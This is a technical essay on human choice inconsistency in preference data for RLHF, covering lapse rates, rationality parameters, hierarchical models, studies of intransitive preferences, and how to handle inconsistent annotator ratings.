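Carbone and Hey (1999), in *Which Error Story is Best?*, compared constant error with white noise separately for each person. They used data from 80 people who faced 100 choices between gambles on two occasions several days apart. After each session, the experimenters picked one question at random and played out the person's chosen gamble for real money. Carbone and Hey combined each error model with nine theories of value and fitted every combination to each person's choices, penalising extra parameters.

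Constant error did better overall, but results varied widely between people. For two of the first four participants, all nine constant-error versions beat all nine white-noise versions. For another, white-noise versions took eight of the top nine places. Carbone and Hey concluded that looking for one best error model for everybody was "seriously misleading", and suggested that the way people err depends on how they make the decision. Careless answers may explain some of the differences more simply. Neither model combined noise with lapses, so a few careless answers to easy questions would make white noise fit badly even for someone who otherwise followed it.

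### Lapses can look like a falling β

Suppose a person has a true β of 2 but lapses on 10% of choices, picking between the two options at random. The probability of choosing the better option is then 0.05 + 0.9 / (1 + exp(−2d)), where d is the difference in value between the options. Christiano and colleagues assumed this form for their raters. A researcher who ignores lapses and calculates β separately at each d will get estimates below 2 that fall as d grows, from about 1.7 at d = 1 to about 1.0 at d = 3.

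| Difference in value | Without lapses | With 10% lapses | β calculated without allowing for lapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 73.1% | 70.8% | 1.77 |
| 1 | 88.1% | 84.3% | 1.68 |
| 2 | 98.2% | 93.4% | 1.32 |
| 3 | 99.8% | 94.8% | 0.97 |

The person seems to become less rational as the choice gets easier. A researcher could report that β is not constant and that the Boltzmann assumption has failed, even though the person follows it exactly on nine choices out of ten.

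Using one β for all the data hides the pattern but doesn't remove the error. If half the pairs have a difference of 0.5 and half a difference of 3, the best single β is 1.07. The easy pairs pull it down because the model's probabilities for them are so extreme. If a model gives the better answer a probability of 99.99% and the person picks the other one, the logarithmic penalty is 9.2. With a 10% lapse rate in the model, the penalty cannot exceed 3.0.

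Wichmann and Hill (2000), in *The psychometric function I*, show how much a single answer can change a fitted curve. Their example is a visual detection task with six levels of difficulty and 50 trials at each. The observer answers the first 49 trials at the easiest level correctly, then blinks on the last and guesses wrong. If the model has no lapse rate, this error lowers the slope of the fitted curve from 1.045 to 0.560. With a lapse rate, the slope is 1.062, almost unchanged.

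They recommend estimating the lapse rate but limiting it to a realistic range. They capped the error rate on the easiest trials at 6%, which in a two-option task corresponds to answering randomly on 12% of trials. They think a participant who really lapses more often needs to be encouraged or replaced. That standard suits a laboratory with a few practised observers better than a large online sample. The study also needs some easy items, because otherwise a high lapse rate and a low β can produce the same answers.

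In RLHF, lapses distort the values instead. Developers normally fix β and estimate the value of each answer. If they set β to its true level of 2 and people lapse 10% of the time, they will estimate a difference in value of 0.5 as 0.44 and a difference of 3 as only 1.45. The estimated difference between a pair can't exceed 1.47, however much better one answer is. The answers will still be ranked correctly, but the reward model will underestimate how bad the worst ones are.

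### What averaging hides

Pooling choices from different people can produce a curve that describes none of them. Suppose half the participants have β = 0.3, half have β = 3, and nobody lapses.

| Difference in value | People with β = 0.3 | People with β = 3 | Everyone together | β calculated from the combined figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 54% | 82% | 68% | 1.48 |
| 1 | 57% | 95% | 76% | 1.17 |
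| 3 | 71% | over 99.9% | 86% | 0.59 |

The calculated β falls as the choice gets easier, as it does with lapses. To tell the two explanations apart, the researcher has to look at each person's error rate. If everybody lapsed on 10% of choices, each person would get about 5% of the easy pairs wrong. In this mixture, on pairs with a difference of 3, half the people choose wrongly 29% of the time and the other half almost never do.

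Opposite preferences are harder to detect, because they can cancel out. As *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows, a group with evenly opposed preferences can generate the same data as a group that is indifferent. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, describe three explanations for an even split between A and B:

- everybody's preference varies from moment to moment;
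- half the people always prefer A and the other half always prefer B;
- nobody has a preference, but the form requires an answer.

When labels conflict, a developer might collect more if the cause is random variation, build a personalised system if people disagree, and ask a better question if they have no preference. Saravanan and colleagues prove that no number of anonymous forced choices can distinguish these cases. Offering a "no preference" option identifies the people who have none, and asking the same people twice shows how much of the disagreement is lasting. If different people disagree with each other more often than they contradict their own earlier answers, the extra disagreement comes from stable differences between them.

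They tested this only on artificial data, but *WorldJen* (2026), a benchmark for AI-generated video, contains both figures. Different annotators disagreed on 33.1% of 750 pairs of videos. One annotator judged all the pairs twice and changed 10.3% of the answers. If that annotator was typical, about two thirds of the disagreement (22.8 points out of 33.1) was lasting. The true share could be smaller, because the annotator may have remembered some earlier answers and so appeared more consistent than they were.

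Training a reward model on a mixture of opposed preferences can also teach it irrelevant cues such as text format, which tended to happen in early experiments for *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025).

### Estimating individuals and the population together

Fitting each person separately avoids these problems but usually takes too much data. If a person with β = 2 makes 40 choices between options whose values differ by 1, the standard error of their estimated β is about 0.49, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 1 to 3. If someone chooses the better option every time, no finite β fits their choices best.

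Hierarchical estimation is a compromise between fitting everybody separately and pretending they are all the same. When the experimenter has fixed the values in advance, it works like this:

1. Write the formula for a single choice, with a separate β and lapse rate for each person.
2. Describe how people vary. A common assumption is that the logarithm of β follows a bell curve across the population, with an unknown mean and spread. Using the logarithm keeps every β positive.
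3. State which values are plausible before seeing the data, for example that lapse rates above 30% are unlikely.
4. Estimate everything together. The choices of all the participants determine the population's mean and spread, which in turn inform the estimate for each person.
5. Report the spread and its uncertainty as well as the mean, since the spread shows whether people really share one β.

The fourth step pulls uncertain estimates towards the middle of the population. Suppose the population's typical β is 1 and the logarithm of β has a standard deviation of 0.5 across people. The estimate from one person's choices is β = 3, with a standard error of 0.5 on the logarithmic scale. The two sources are equally precise, so the combined estimate is halfway between them on that scale, at 1.7. With four times as many choices, the standard error would halve, the person's data would get 80% of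 the weight, and the combined estimate would be 2.4.

*E³mo-Bench* (2026), a benchmark on emotions, uses a simpler version of a hierarchical model for its human annotators. It puts a fixed prior with a mean of 0.83 on each annotator's reliability, so that a few answers can't push the estimate to 0 or 1. A full hierarchical model would estimate that prior from the data.

The bell curve is an assumption, though it seems more realistic than dividing annotators into good and bad, at least in one dataset on harmful content, where Ghafouri and colleagues found that inconsistency varied continuously from person to person. But a hierarchical model normally allows people to differ only within one theory of choice. Harrison and Rutström (2009), in *Expected Utility Theory and Prospect Theory*, argue against describing a whole sample by one "representative agent" and consider two theories of choice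 for the same data. A study of RLHF could likewise consider both partial return and regret.

Several methods estimate both the value of each item and a separate β, or a similar parameter, for each annotator. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) compares some of them on crowdsourced judgments from real people. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) instead estimates how often each annotator's label matches the inferred true preference. These methods work well when there is a right answer and some annotators are better than others at identifying it. But they measure reliability by agreement with a shared scale. If 70% of annotators want short answers and 30% want long ones, the methods will treat the minority as unreliable and give their choices less weight, even if each of them is perfectly consistent.

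### Separating β from the scale of value

Hierarchical estimation can't separate β from the scale of value, because doubling every value and halving every β leaves each choice probability the same. If everyone shares the same values, a researcher can set the typical β to 1, estimate each annotator's β relative to it, and find, for example, that one annotator is twice as sensitive to value as another. If people's values also differ, this comparison fails, because an annotator who chooses more consistently may have a higher β or may care more about the difference between the options.

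One solution is to fix the values with money, and another is to include gambles. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) proves that a sufficiently varied set of gambles determines both the values and a parameter equivalent to β, once the worst outcome is set at 0 and the best at 1. For example, if someone is indifferent between a decent answer and a gamble with a 60% chance of the best answer and a 40% chance of the worst, the decent answer is worth 0.6. With this scale, comparing β between people requires assuming that the difference between the worst and best outcomes matters equally to all of them.

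RLHF estimates how much better one answer is than another from how often people choose the worse one, so a mistake in the error model becomes a mistake in the reward. Someone who always chose the better answer would reveal the order of the answers but not how much better each was than the next. *Learning to Recommend in Unknown Games* (2026) proves a version of this for games, where learning the players' values becomes impossible as β grows without limit.

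### Comparing models on new choices

Researchers usually compare models by cross-entropy, the average logarithmic penalty per choice, on choices held out from fitting, as Knox and colleagues did. Here are the expected scores for three models, each with its best parameters, on choices made with β = 2 and 10% lapses. Half the pairs differ in value by 0.5 and half by 3.

| Model | Prediction at 0.5 | Prediction at 3 | Cross-entropy |
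|---|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann noise with lapses | 71% | 95% | 0.404 |
| Boltzmann noise alone | 63% | 96% | 0.412 |
| Constant error | 83% | 83% | 0.459 |
| Coin flip | 50% | 50% | 0.693 |

The top two models have nearly equal scores, but one estimates β as 2 and the other as 1.07. Models that predict choices almost equally well can therefore lead a study to very different conclusions about people. Accuracy alone would not distinguish the three models, because each gives the better option the higher probability in every choice.

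The test measures different things depending on which data the researcher holds back. Holding back random choices tests whether a model can fill gaps for people and items it has already seen, and a separate β for each person will often help. Holding back whole people is closer to what a developer faces when new annotators arrive, because their βs are unknown and the model has to average its predictions over the population. Putting the average β into the formula instead gives the wrong answer. In the earlier mixture of people with β = 0.3 and β = 3, the average β of 1.65 gives a prediction of 99% correct choices at a difference of 3, but the real figure is 86%.

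To hold back items, researchers fit the model without any of the choices that involve them. Only a model that estimates an answer's value from features such as accuracy or length can then make predictions about the held-back answers, because a model that estimates a separate value for each answer has no data on them. This is the hardest of these tests and the most relevant to RLHF, since a reward model has to score answers that nobody has compared.

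### Recovering known parameters

Before trusting an estimated β, a researcher should check that the analysis can recover a known β from simulated choices. The researcher chooses realistic values of β and the lapse rate, simulates choices for the planned number of people and items, fits the model to those choices, and compares the estimates with the true values. Repeating this a few hundred times shows whether the estimates are biased and how much they vary.

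A study that uses only pairs with a difference of 3 would fail this check. People with β = 2 and 10% lapses choose the better answer 94.8% of the time, but so do people with β = 0.97 who never lapse. The study could not distinguish the two groups, however much data it collected. Adding pairs with a difference of 0.5 would make this possible, because the first group would choose the better answer in 71% of those pairs and the second in 62%. Wichmann and Hill found in similar simulations that the bias from ignoring lapses depended heavily on which levels of difficulty the experimenter chose.

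The researcher should also simulate data from each rival model, fit all the models to each simulated dataset, and check whether the one that generated the data is selected. If a model with lapses is regularly selected for data simulated from a mixture of βs, then its selection for the real data is weak evidence of inattention. Even if the correct model is selected every time, this only shows that the analysis works when one of the candidate models is true.

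### The ceiling on accuracy

People's inconsistency limits how accurately any model can predict their choices. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared the same pairs of AI answers twice, three days apart, and preferred the same answer both times in 68% of 75 comparisons.

That doesn't mean that the best possible model would be right 68% of the time. Ignoring ties, suppose that people choose their usual favourite in every pair with probability 0.8. They will agree with themselves 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time, and a model that always predicts the favourite will be right 80% of the time. Alternatively, suppose that they are certain about 36% of the pairs and toss a coin for the rest. They will again agree with themselves 68% of the time, but no model can be right more than 68% of the time. For a repeat rate r, the ceiling lies between

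r and (1 + √(2r − 1)) / 2

The small sample adds at least 10 points of uncertainty either way to the 68%.

A model that makes the same prediction for everybody has a lower accuracy ceiling than a personalised one. In *WorldJen*, annotators agreed with each other on 66.9% of pairs, so the ceiling for a shared prediction is between 67% and 79%. For the annotator who matched 89.7% of their own answers, the ceiling for a personal prediction is between 90% and 95%. A shared reward model that is 75% accurate on single judgments might therefore have little room to improve, while a personalised one could still improve a lot. Benchmarks that use the majority vote of several annotators have a higher ceiling, because voting removes some of the noise.

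Researchers can also raise the ceiling by dropping difficult pairs. In the memory study, "slightly better" judgments were the least consistent, so the researchers tested their models only on pairs where the person had called one answer "much better". This gives a cleaner test of whether a model can predict which answer people prefer, but it removes the close choices needed to estimate β.

### Adjusting β for cognitive bias

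Instead of giving each annotator one fixed β, some newer methods that Liu, Shi and Sun review let β depend on the type of prompt or on the annotator's background. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, go further and set β for each comparison. A language model estimates the probability D that the chosen answer reflects a cognitive bias, and the method then calculates

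β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D)))

where θ is the threshold for suspicion and k sets how sharply β falls around it. With θ = 0.5 and k = 10, for example, a choice with D = 0.2 gets a β of 0.95, and one with D = 0.8 gets 0.05. The score depends on the answer chosen, so an annotator who avoids a trap keeps a high β.

Horter and colleagues created preference labels without annotators. They took questions designed to provoke biases such as anchoring, paired the unbiased answer with a biased one, and labelled the biased answer as preferred three times out of four. They then trained language models on these labels and tested them on new questions. On the larger of two datasets, the model trained with an adjusted β gave the unbiased answer 67.6% of the time, compared with 42.4% before training and about 1.8% after training with a fixed β.

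Under this formula, no fixed β could work, because each pair has three labels that favour the biased answer and one that favours the unbiased answer, and a common β changes the strength of all four equally. The unbiased answer can get the higher reward only if its label's β is more than three times that of each biased label. When there were five biased labels for each unbiased one, the β had to be more than five times as large, and the success rate fell to 53.5%.

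The correction therefore depends on how accurately the language model detects the bias. For the 21 types of bias that it detected with more than 85% accuracy, the results improved by more than 80 percentage points. For the four types where its accuracy was below 55%, the results improved by at most 1 point. Horter and colleagues also used questions with known answers to choose θ and k. They acknowledge a risk of paternalism in letting a language model overrule what people say they prefer, but argue that they allow this only where psychologists have long documented errors. That defence is stronger for errors in judging probability than for tastes in tone or length.

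The experiment shows that a good bias detector can rescue training from bad labels, but it did not test whether a lower β describes biased people. A lower β can't describe the simulated annotators, who chose the better answer only 25% of the time. Under the Boltzmann formula, any positive β puts that figure above 50%, and β = 0 puts it at 50%. Modelling these annotators would require a separate term for the bias, like the one for length in the earlier example. Researchers could check whether real annotators also need such a term by asking people the same questions and seeing whether their error rate levels off at 50% as D rises or goes well above it.

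## Telling random inconsistency from a real violation

If an annotator chooses answer A over B, B over C, and C over A, no ranking of the three answers fits all three choices. The annotator may still have a ranking, because preference models allow for mistakes and a single mistake can produce this cycle. Such contradictions count against the assumption that annotators have a ranking only if they occur more often than random mistakes would explain, or follow a pattern that random mistakes would not produce.

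### How often error alone produces contradictions

Suppose a person ranks A above B above C and has an independent 15% chance of making a mistake on each choice. If a researcher asks about the same pair twice, the answers differ when exactly one is a mistake, which happens 2 × 0.15 × 0.85 = 25.5% of the time.

Choices among the three pairs can form a cycle in two directions. If the person's only mistake is between A and C, they choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, which has a probability of 0.85 × 0.85 × 0.15 = 10.8%. If they get A against C right and both other pairs wrong, the cycle runs the other way, which has a probability of 0.15 × 0.15 × 0.85 = 1.9%. In total, 12.75% of triples form a cycle even though the person has a fixed ranking.

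Random mistakes rarely produce the same cycle twice. If the researcher asks about all three pairs a second time, the same cycle appears in both rounds only 1.2% of the time (0.108² + 0.019²).

| Person | Answers to a repeated pair differ | Three pairs form a cycle | Same cycle in both rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a ranking, 15% errors | 25.5% | 12.75% | 1.2% |
| Has a cyclic preference, 15% errors | 25.5% | 61.75% | 37.7% |
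| Guesses | 50% | 25% | 3.1% |

One round of choices often can't distinguish these cases. Suppose 25% of the triples in a study form a cycle. This could happen if every choice were a guess. It could also happen if people had a ranking for three quarters of the triples and a cyclic preference for the rest, and made errors in 15% of all choices. A second round would distinguish the two explanations. Guessers would change half their answers and repeat the same cycle in 3% of triples, while the other group would change 25.5% of their answers and repeat the cycle in 10% of triples.

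Repeated items also show how large the error rate is. If a person's preference stays the same and r is the share of repeated items with different answers, the error rate is

e = (1 − √(1 − 2r)) / 2

Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, describes a choice between two gambles, one plainly better than the other. If people reverse their answer 18% of the time when asked again, the error rate is 10%, so finding that 10% choose the worse gamble is no evidence that anyone prefers it.

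Estimating one person's error rate takes many repeated questions. Someone with a true rate of 15% could easily change 2 to 9 of 20 answers when asked again, which would suggest error rates from 5% to 34%.

Error alone can also make a cycle more common than its reverse, by a factor of more than five in the example above. Testing whether a predicted cycle occurs significantly more often than its reverse can therefore mislead, and Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011) point out in *Transitivity of Preferences* that some researchers have used this test. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, both directions are equally likely for any one person, because the differences in value around a cycle add up to zero. Unequal frequencies would therefore count against that formula, but not against the existence of a ranking.

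### Cycles in choices between gambles

Psychologists have argued for decades over whether an experiment Amos Tversky published in 1969 found real cycles in people's choices. He used five gambles in which larger prizes came with smaller chances of winning. In a later version with updated prizes, the gambles ranged from a 7 in 24 chance of $28.00 to an 11 in 24 chance of $22.40. Tversky expected people to choose in a cycle, ignoring the small difference in chances between neighbouring gambles and taking the larger prize, but choosing the better chance when comparing the two gambles at the ends.

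Tversky tested 18 students and kept the eight who showed this pattern. Over five weekly sessions, they chose from each of the ten pairs 20 times. He reported that five of the eight violated weak stochastic transitivity, the rule that someone who chooses A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, must also choose A over C at least half the time. In 1985, Iverson and Falmagne found an error in the statistical test, and after they corrected it, only one violation was significant. With more accurate methods, the number is three, according to *Violations of transitive preference* (Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues, 2024).

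Regenwetter and colleagues objected that people can break this rule without ever having a cyclic preference. Their example is an adviser who always meets a student at the nearest of three places and teaches in a different building each day. By distance, the places rank ABC on Mondays, BCA on Wednesdays and CAB on Fridays. Over many weeks, the adviser chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two thirds of the time, although the places have a clear ranking every day.

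They therefore tested a version of the random preference account, in which a person may draw a different ranking for each choice. It implies the triangle inequality:

P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1

The adviser just satisfies the inequality, since 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1. Someone who chooses A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time and A over C 70% of the time violates it, although these choices satisfy Tversky's rule. The inequality is much less strict than the Bradley-Terry formula. If people choose A over B and B over C 73% of the time each, the inequality requires them to choose A over C at least 46% of the time, while Bradley-Terry requires 88%. Choices can therefore refute Bradley-Terry without being evidence of cyclic preferences.

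Regenwetter and colleagues found a significant violation of the triangle inequalities for one of the eight students in Tversky's data. They then ran a new study with 18 students, whom they did not screen, and three sets of gambles. Of the 54 datasets, two had significant violations, about as many as chance would produce. Both came from the same student. The number of cycles poorly predicted which datasets violated the inequalities. The two with violations contained 29 and 46 cycles out of 200 triples, while another contained 55 without a significant violation. Choosing at random would produce about 50 cycles.

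### Birnbaum's true-and-error model

Birnbaum agreed that the evidence for Tversky's cycles was weak, but argued that overall choice percentages can't show whether a person's preferences are cyclic. Suppose one person chooses between A and B, B and C, and A and C in each of 100 rounds, following the ranking ABC in 33 rounds, CAB in 33 and BCA in 34. Another person makes cyclic choices in every round, choosing A over B, B over C and C over A in 66 rounds and the reverse in 34. Both people choose A over B, B over C, and C over A about two thirds of the time. Researchers have to look at the three answers from each round together to see that only the first person's choices fit a ranking.

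Birnbaum's alternative is the true-and-error model. It assumes that a person's true preferences stay fixed within a block of questions, though they may change between blocks and may form a cycle. Mistakes are independent, and each question has its own error rate, which researchers estimate by asking it twice in the same block. If a share p of people truly prefer the safer of two gambles, the probability of choosing it both times is

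p(1 − e)² + (1 − p)e²

because a person either prefers it and makes no mistake or prefers the other gamble and makes two.

In one experiment by Birnbaum and Gutierrez, 327 people answered each question twice. On one question, 71 of them changed their answer, whereas about 146 would have if the two answers had been independent. This difference clearly rejects independence across the whole group, but it would appear in any group whose members have different preferences. The result also only weakly supports the true-and-error model, whose one testable prediction for a single repeated question is that people switch equally often in each direction. Here 31 switched one way and 40 the other. Analysing three questions together is a stronger test. Birnbaum and Gutierrez did this for three gambles and estimated that only about 1% of people had truly cyclic preferences among them.

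The remaining dispute was whether one person's repeated choices are independent, as the statistical test used by Regenwetter and colleagues assumes. Birnbaum reanalysed their data and found that, for 15 of the 18 students, rounds close together in time tended to be more alike than rounds far apart, which suggests that the students' preferences drifted. In *Reply*, Cha, Choi and colleagues (2013) used another test of independence and found significant results in only 17 of 540 cases, about 3%. They also showed that two further tests by Birnbaum had unknown false-positive rates and gave different results for the same people with other gambles.

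That is a fair criticism of those tests, but the test Cha and colleagues preferred is weak at detecting drift. It counts how often a person switches between consecutive answers to the same question. Suppose someone chooses a gamble 20% of the time in the first ten trials and 80% in the last ten. This person would make about 6.4 switches on average, compared with the 9.5 expected if nothing had changed. The result would be significant only with 5 or fewer switches.

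The true-and-error model itself assumes that true preferences stay fixed between the two repeats in a block. Birnbaum and Quan (2020), in *Note on Birnbaum and Wan (2020)*, simulated data from 57 models and concluded that the analysis tolerates some violations of its assumptions.

Later evidence is mixed. *Risky decision making*, a 2016 study, notes that several attempts to replicate Tversky's pattern failed, but *Intransitive preferences or choice errors* reports that Birnbaum's true-and-error analysis generally supported the evidence of cycles that Butler and Pogrebna published in 2018. Ranyard and colleagues reanalysed Tversky's data and four replications with two models that can produce cycles. For two thirds of the participants about whom the models made predictions, a version that predicts violations of Tversky's rule fitted best. However, participants in Tversky's study and one of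 the replications were selected because they seemed likely to show cycles, so this share is not an estimate for people in general.

Some people probably have cyclic preferences for gambles designed to produce them, but most people's choices are compatible with a ranking. None of these studies asked people to compare AI answers, which differ in more ways than the prize and probability of a gamble, so cycles could be more common among annotators.

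A study of annotators could use the same logic to separate mistakes from changes of mind. Suppose people change 20% of their answers when a question reappears in the same session and 30% when it reappears a week later. If true preferences stay fixed within a session, the 20% reflects error alone. If a share c of preferences reverse during the week, the expected rate of changed answers is 0.2 + 0.6c, so a rate of 30% means about one preference in six has reversed. But people may remember their earlier answers within a session, which would make the error rate look too low and the change in preferences too large.

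### Four kinds of annotation

The studies of gambles assume that people have preferences, even if those preferences vary or form cycles. Ghafouri and colleagues question that assumption for RLHF in a 2026 position paper at ICML, a machine learning conference. They sort annotators' responses into four categories.

A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no preference to report, so it contains no information about their values. The idea comes from the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that many people gave only weakly related answers when asked the same political question months apart.

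A constructed preference is one a person forms while answering, from whatever considerations come to mind. For example, people respond differently to a 90% survival rate and a 10% mortality rate. Such an answer still shows what the person cares about when the question is put that way.

A genuine preference reflects what the person values, even if it isn't fully settled, whereas a measurement artifact comes from a problem with the task, such as a confusing scale or an answer the annotator didn't read.

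The clearest evidence comes from PRISM, a dataset in which people rated chatbot answers on a 100-point scale. Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which the same annotator scored the same answer to the same prompt, from the same model, at least 15 points apart. The average difference was 35 points. One annotator scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

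| Category | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 (57%) | A polite reply to "Hello", scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 (32%) | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact | 4 (9%) | A reply that only repeated the prompt, scored 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 (2%) | A reply agreeing with a political statement, scored 63 and 85 |

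Ghafouri and colleagues selected only cases that were already inconsistent, and they say that this rules out estimating how common each category is. The table therefore does not show that 57% of annotations are non-attitudes. Finding 44 large differences would be alarming if annotators had rated 50 identical exchanges twice, but if they had rated 5,000, it would be less than 1%.

The categories also depend on the researchers' interpretation. They classified each case partly by asking whether anybody could plausibly hold a preference about that kind of content. They decided that nobody could for greetings and thanks, which helps explain why all 18 such cases were classified as non-attitudes. But an annotator who gave a greeting 10 points may have found it useless or scored it relative to other answers they had just read. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that a non-attitude and a very unstable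 constructed preference can produce the same scores.

### Similar prompts are not repeated prompts

To estimate how common inconsistency is, Ghafouri and colleagues used software to find pairs of prompts with similar meanings. They counted a pair as inconsistent if the same annotator's scores were at least 15 points apart. By this standard, 136 of 683 pairs (20%) were inconsistent in PRISM, as were 240 of 673 (36%) in PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of requests to AI systems.

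They chose 15 points because it is about one standard deviation of the shifts in an annotator's scores. But if shifts follow a bell curve, about 32% of them will exceed one standard deviation, whatever causes them. The threshold therefore identifies large shifts but doesn't show that there are more of them than ordinary error would produce. A large shift also may not change the choice that RLHF would record. Someone who scores two answers 80 and 60 one week, then 60 and 40 the next, has moved both scores by 20 points but still prefers the first answer.

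Many of the PRISM pairs were not repeats. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs, 135 had identical prompts, but only 65 of those also had identical answers. In the other 70, the annotator may have thought one answer was better. Differences between answers probably also explain the paper's much higher figure of 56%, the median PRISM annotator's rate of inconsistency on similar pairs. In a robustness check with a far larger pool of pairs, the overall rate was 54–55% whether the prompts were loosely similar or identical. If differences in prompt wording were responsible, the rate should have fallen as the prompts became more alike.

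PluriHarms contains no identical repeats, so its error rate can't be calculated directly. The researchers judged three of its seven pairs of similar requests to be equivalent. For those three pairs, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points.

| Equivalent pair | Average scores | More than 30 points apart |
|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |
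| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |

Readers may not all see the two reactor requests as equivalent. One is for ways to increase reactivity rapidly while ignoring alarms, and the other is for ways to maximise power output while suppressing automatic shutdown. The average score was 15 points lower for the second, so annotators' scores tended to shift in the same direction. Superficial wording may have swayed them, or they may have thought one request sounded like sabotage and the other like reckless engineering.

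The app pair is better evidence of individual instability, because more than a fifth of annotators changed their ratings by over 30 points even though the two averages are nearly equal. But the two requests also differ in content, since one rules out exploiting the weaknesses and the other asks for detailed steps. Having people rate the same request twice, as well as the reworded version, would separate the effect of wording from ordinary error.

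On the other four pairs, the researchers decided in advance which request was more harmful. In 7.9% of cases, annotators scored the less harmful request more than 15 points higher. In one case, the annotator gave 6 points to a graphic request about animal cruelty and 100 to a milder one. The researchers classify such reversals as non-attitudes but accept that the annotator may have misread the scale.

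### Does filtering remove noise or a viewpoint?

The most striking claim by Ghafouri and colleagues is that removing highly inconsistent annotators changes the majority verdict on whether a request is harmful for 18.6% of requests. It relies on a different measure of inconsistency, calculated as follows:

1. Three language models sort the requests into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and the researchers keep only the labels on which all three agree.
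2. For each theme in which an annotator rated at least five requests, calculate the variance of those ratings.
3. Divide it by the average variance of equally large random sets of requests that the same annotator rated.

A ratio near 1 means the annotator's scores vary as much within the theme as across unrelated requests. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret this as a sign of weak or absent preferences. Most annotators had an average ratio below 1, so their scores had some structure.

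But requests on the same theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are. Suppose one annotator scores five privacy requests 80 each because the topic is sensitive. Another scores them 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 because some ask for public facts and others for help with stalking. The first annotator has a ratio of 0, while the second could easily have a ratio of 1 and would count as inconsistent even if they gave exactly the same scores a week later.

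Annotators with ratios below the median gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher, on average, than the rest. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency makes judgments more permissive. Alternatively, people who distinguish mild requests from serious ones may have higher ratios and lower average ratings, in which case the filter removes their viewpoint. Distinguishing these explanations would require repeated ratings of the same requests.

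The 18.6% figure is also hard to interpret. The researchers repeatedly drew panels of five annotators and called a request harmful if most of the panel scored it above 50. Compared with panels drawn from all annotators, the majority verdict changed for 17 requests when they used only annotators with low ratios, and for 11 when they used only those with high ratios. The appendix doesn't give the total number of requests, so 18.6% could mean 17 out of about 91, or 28 (17 plus 11) out of about 150. Removing the low-ratio half, which is supposedly more reliable, also changed 11 verdicts, so some of the changes probably involve close cases that almost any change of panel would affect. Removing a random half of the annotators would show how many.

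Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention does not explain the results, because inconsistencies persist among annotators who pass attention checks, and depend on the wording and type of content. They also argue against relying on better noise models to account for the inconsistencies, because an answer with no information needs different treatment from one that depends on context. This distinction is right in principle, though their data rarely show which kind an answer is. They reject the view that errors average out, because some may be systematic.

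They answer the objection about cost with an example in which repeating 5% of items adds $250 to a $5,000 annotation budget. They concede that nobody yet knows how common these problems are across RLHF datasets, or whether filtering or weighting annotators improves the reward model. The PRISM repeats show that some annotators score identical content very differently, which is a good reason to collect more repeats.

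### What to do with inconsistent answers

Researchers have five main options, and the best one depends on the cause of the inconsistency and on what the study is for.

| Option | Appropriate when | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Keep | The study measures consistency, or how real labels behave | Errors distort β and the estimated values |
| Average | People have a stable preference and make independent errors | A precise figure for a preference nobody holds |
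| Weight | People judge the same quality with different accuracy | Less influence for people with minority views |
| Model | The study varied a suspected cause, such as order or wording | A wrong model treats a real preference as an error |
| Exclude | Independent evidence shows that an answer has no information | Removing a viewpoint, or making people look too consistent |

Researchers testing whether preferences are stable have to keep inconsistent answers. In other studies, excluding people for contradicting themselves can remove many ordinary participants. If every participant has a 15% error rate and the researcher requires the same answer both times on five repeated items, 77% will fail, although they are no less reliable than the 23% who pass.

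Averaging works well against random mistakes. With a 15% error rate, the majority of three answers from the same person is wrong only 6% of the time. Averaging doesn't help if the person has no preference. The average of 10, 50 and 100 is 53, but that number doesn't measure how good the greeting was. Averaging also doesn't remove a shared bias, such as the effect of stress that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suspect.

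Weighting annotators by how often they agree with themselves doesn't penalise a consistent minority, but the weights need the right scale. The simplest weight that Ghafouri and colleagues propose is a consistency score, such as the share of repeated items that get the same answer. Someone who guesses between two options will repeat an answer half the time, so they would get half the weight of a perfectly consistent annotator. The best weight for combining independent votes on a question with two equally likely answers is ln((1 − e) / e), where e is the annotator's error rate. This weight is zero for a guesser, and it is about 3.5 times as large for a person with a 5% error rate as for a person with a 30% error rate.

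Modelling is appropriate when the researcher knows the source of the inconsistency. For example, if people favour the answer on the left, adding a term for position to the model can remove that bias, provided the researcher varied the answers' positions. If someone chooses A over B in 75% of contexts, Ghafouri and colleagues accept that it can be defensible to treat this as a weak preference for A. But if the choice depends entirely on how the question is worded, the researcher has to decide which wording matches the judgment the algorithm needs.

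Exclusion is easiest to defend for items that nobody needs to judge on a fine scale, such as replies to greetings. The preregistered plan should list those items.

### Consistent answers to different questions

Test-retest consistency can't reveal that annotators understand a question differently, as in the earlier example of two readings of "helpful".

Differential item functioning analysis can detect such differences by checking whether people who are similar overall respond differently to particular items. Suppose two groups of annotators give the same average harm score to most requests, but one averages 75 on medical questions and the other 45. The scores alone can't show whether the groups interpret "harmful" differently there or share an interpretation and disagree about the risks of medical advice. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing 10 to 20 annotators about how they reached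 their judgments, and replacing broad criteria with specific ones, such as accuracy and completeness.

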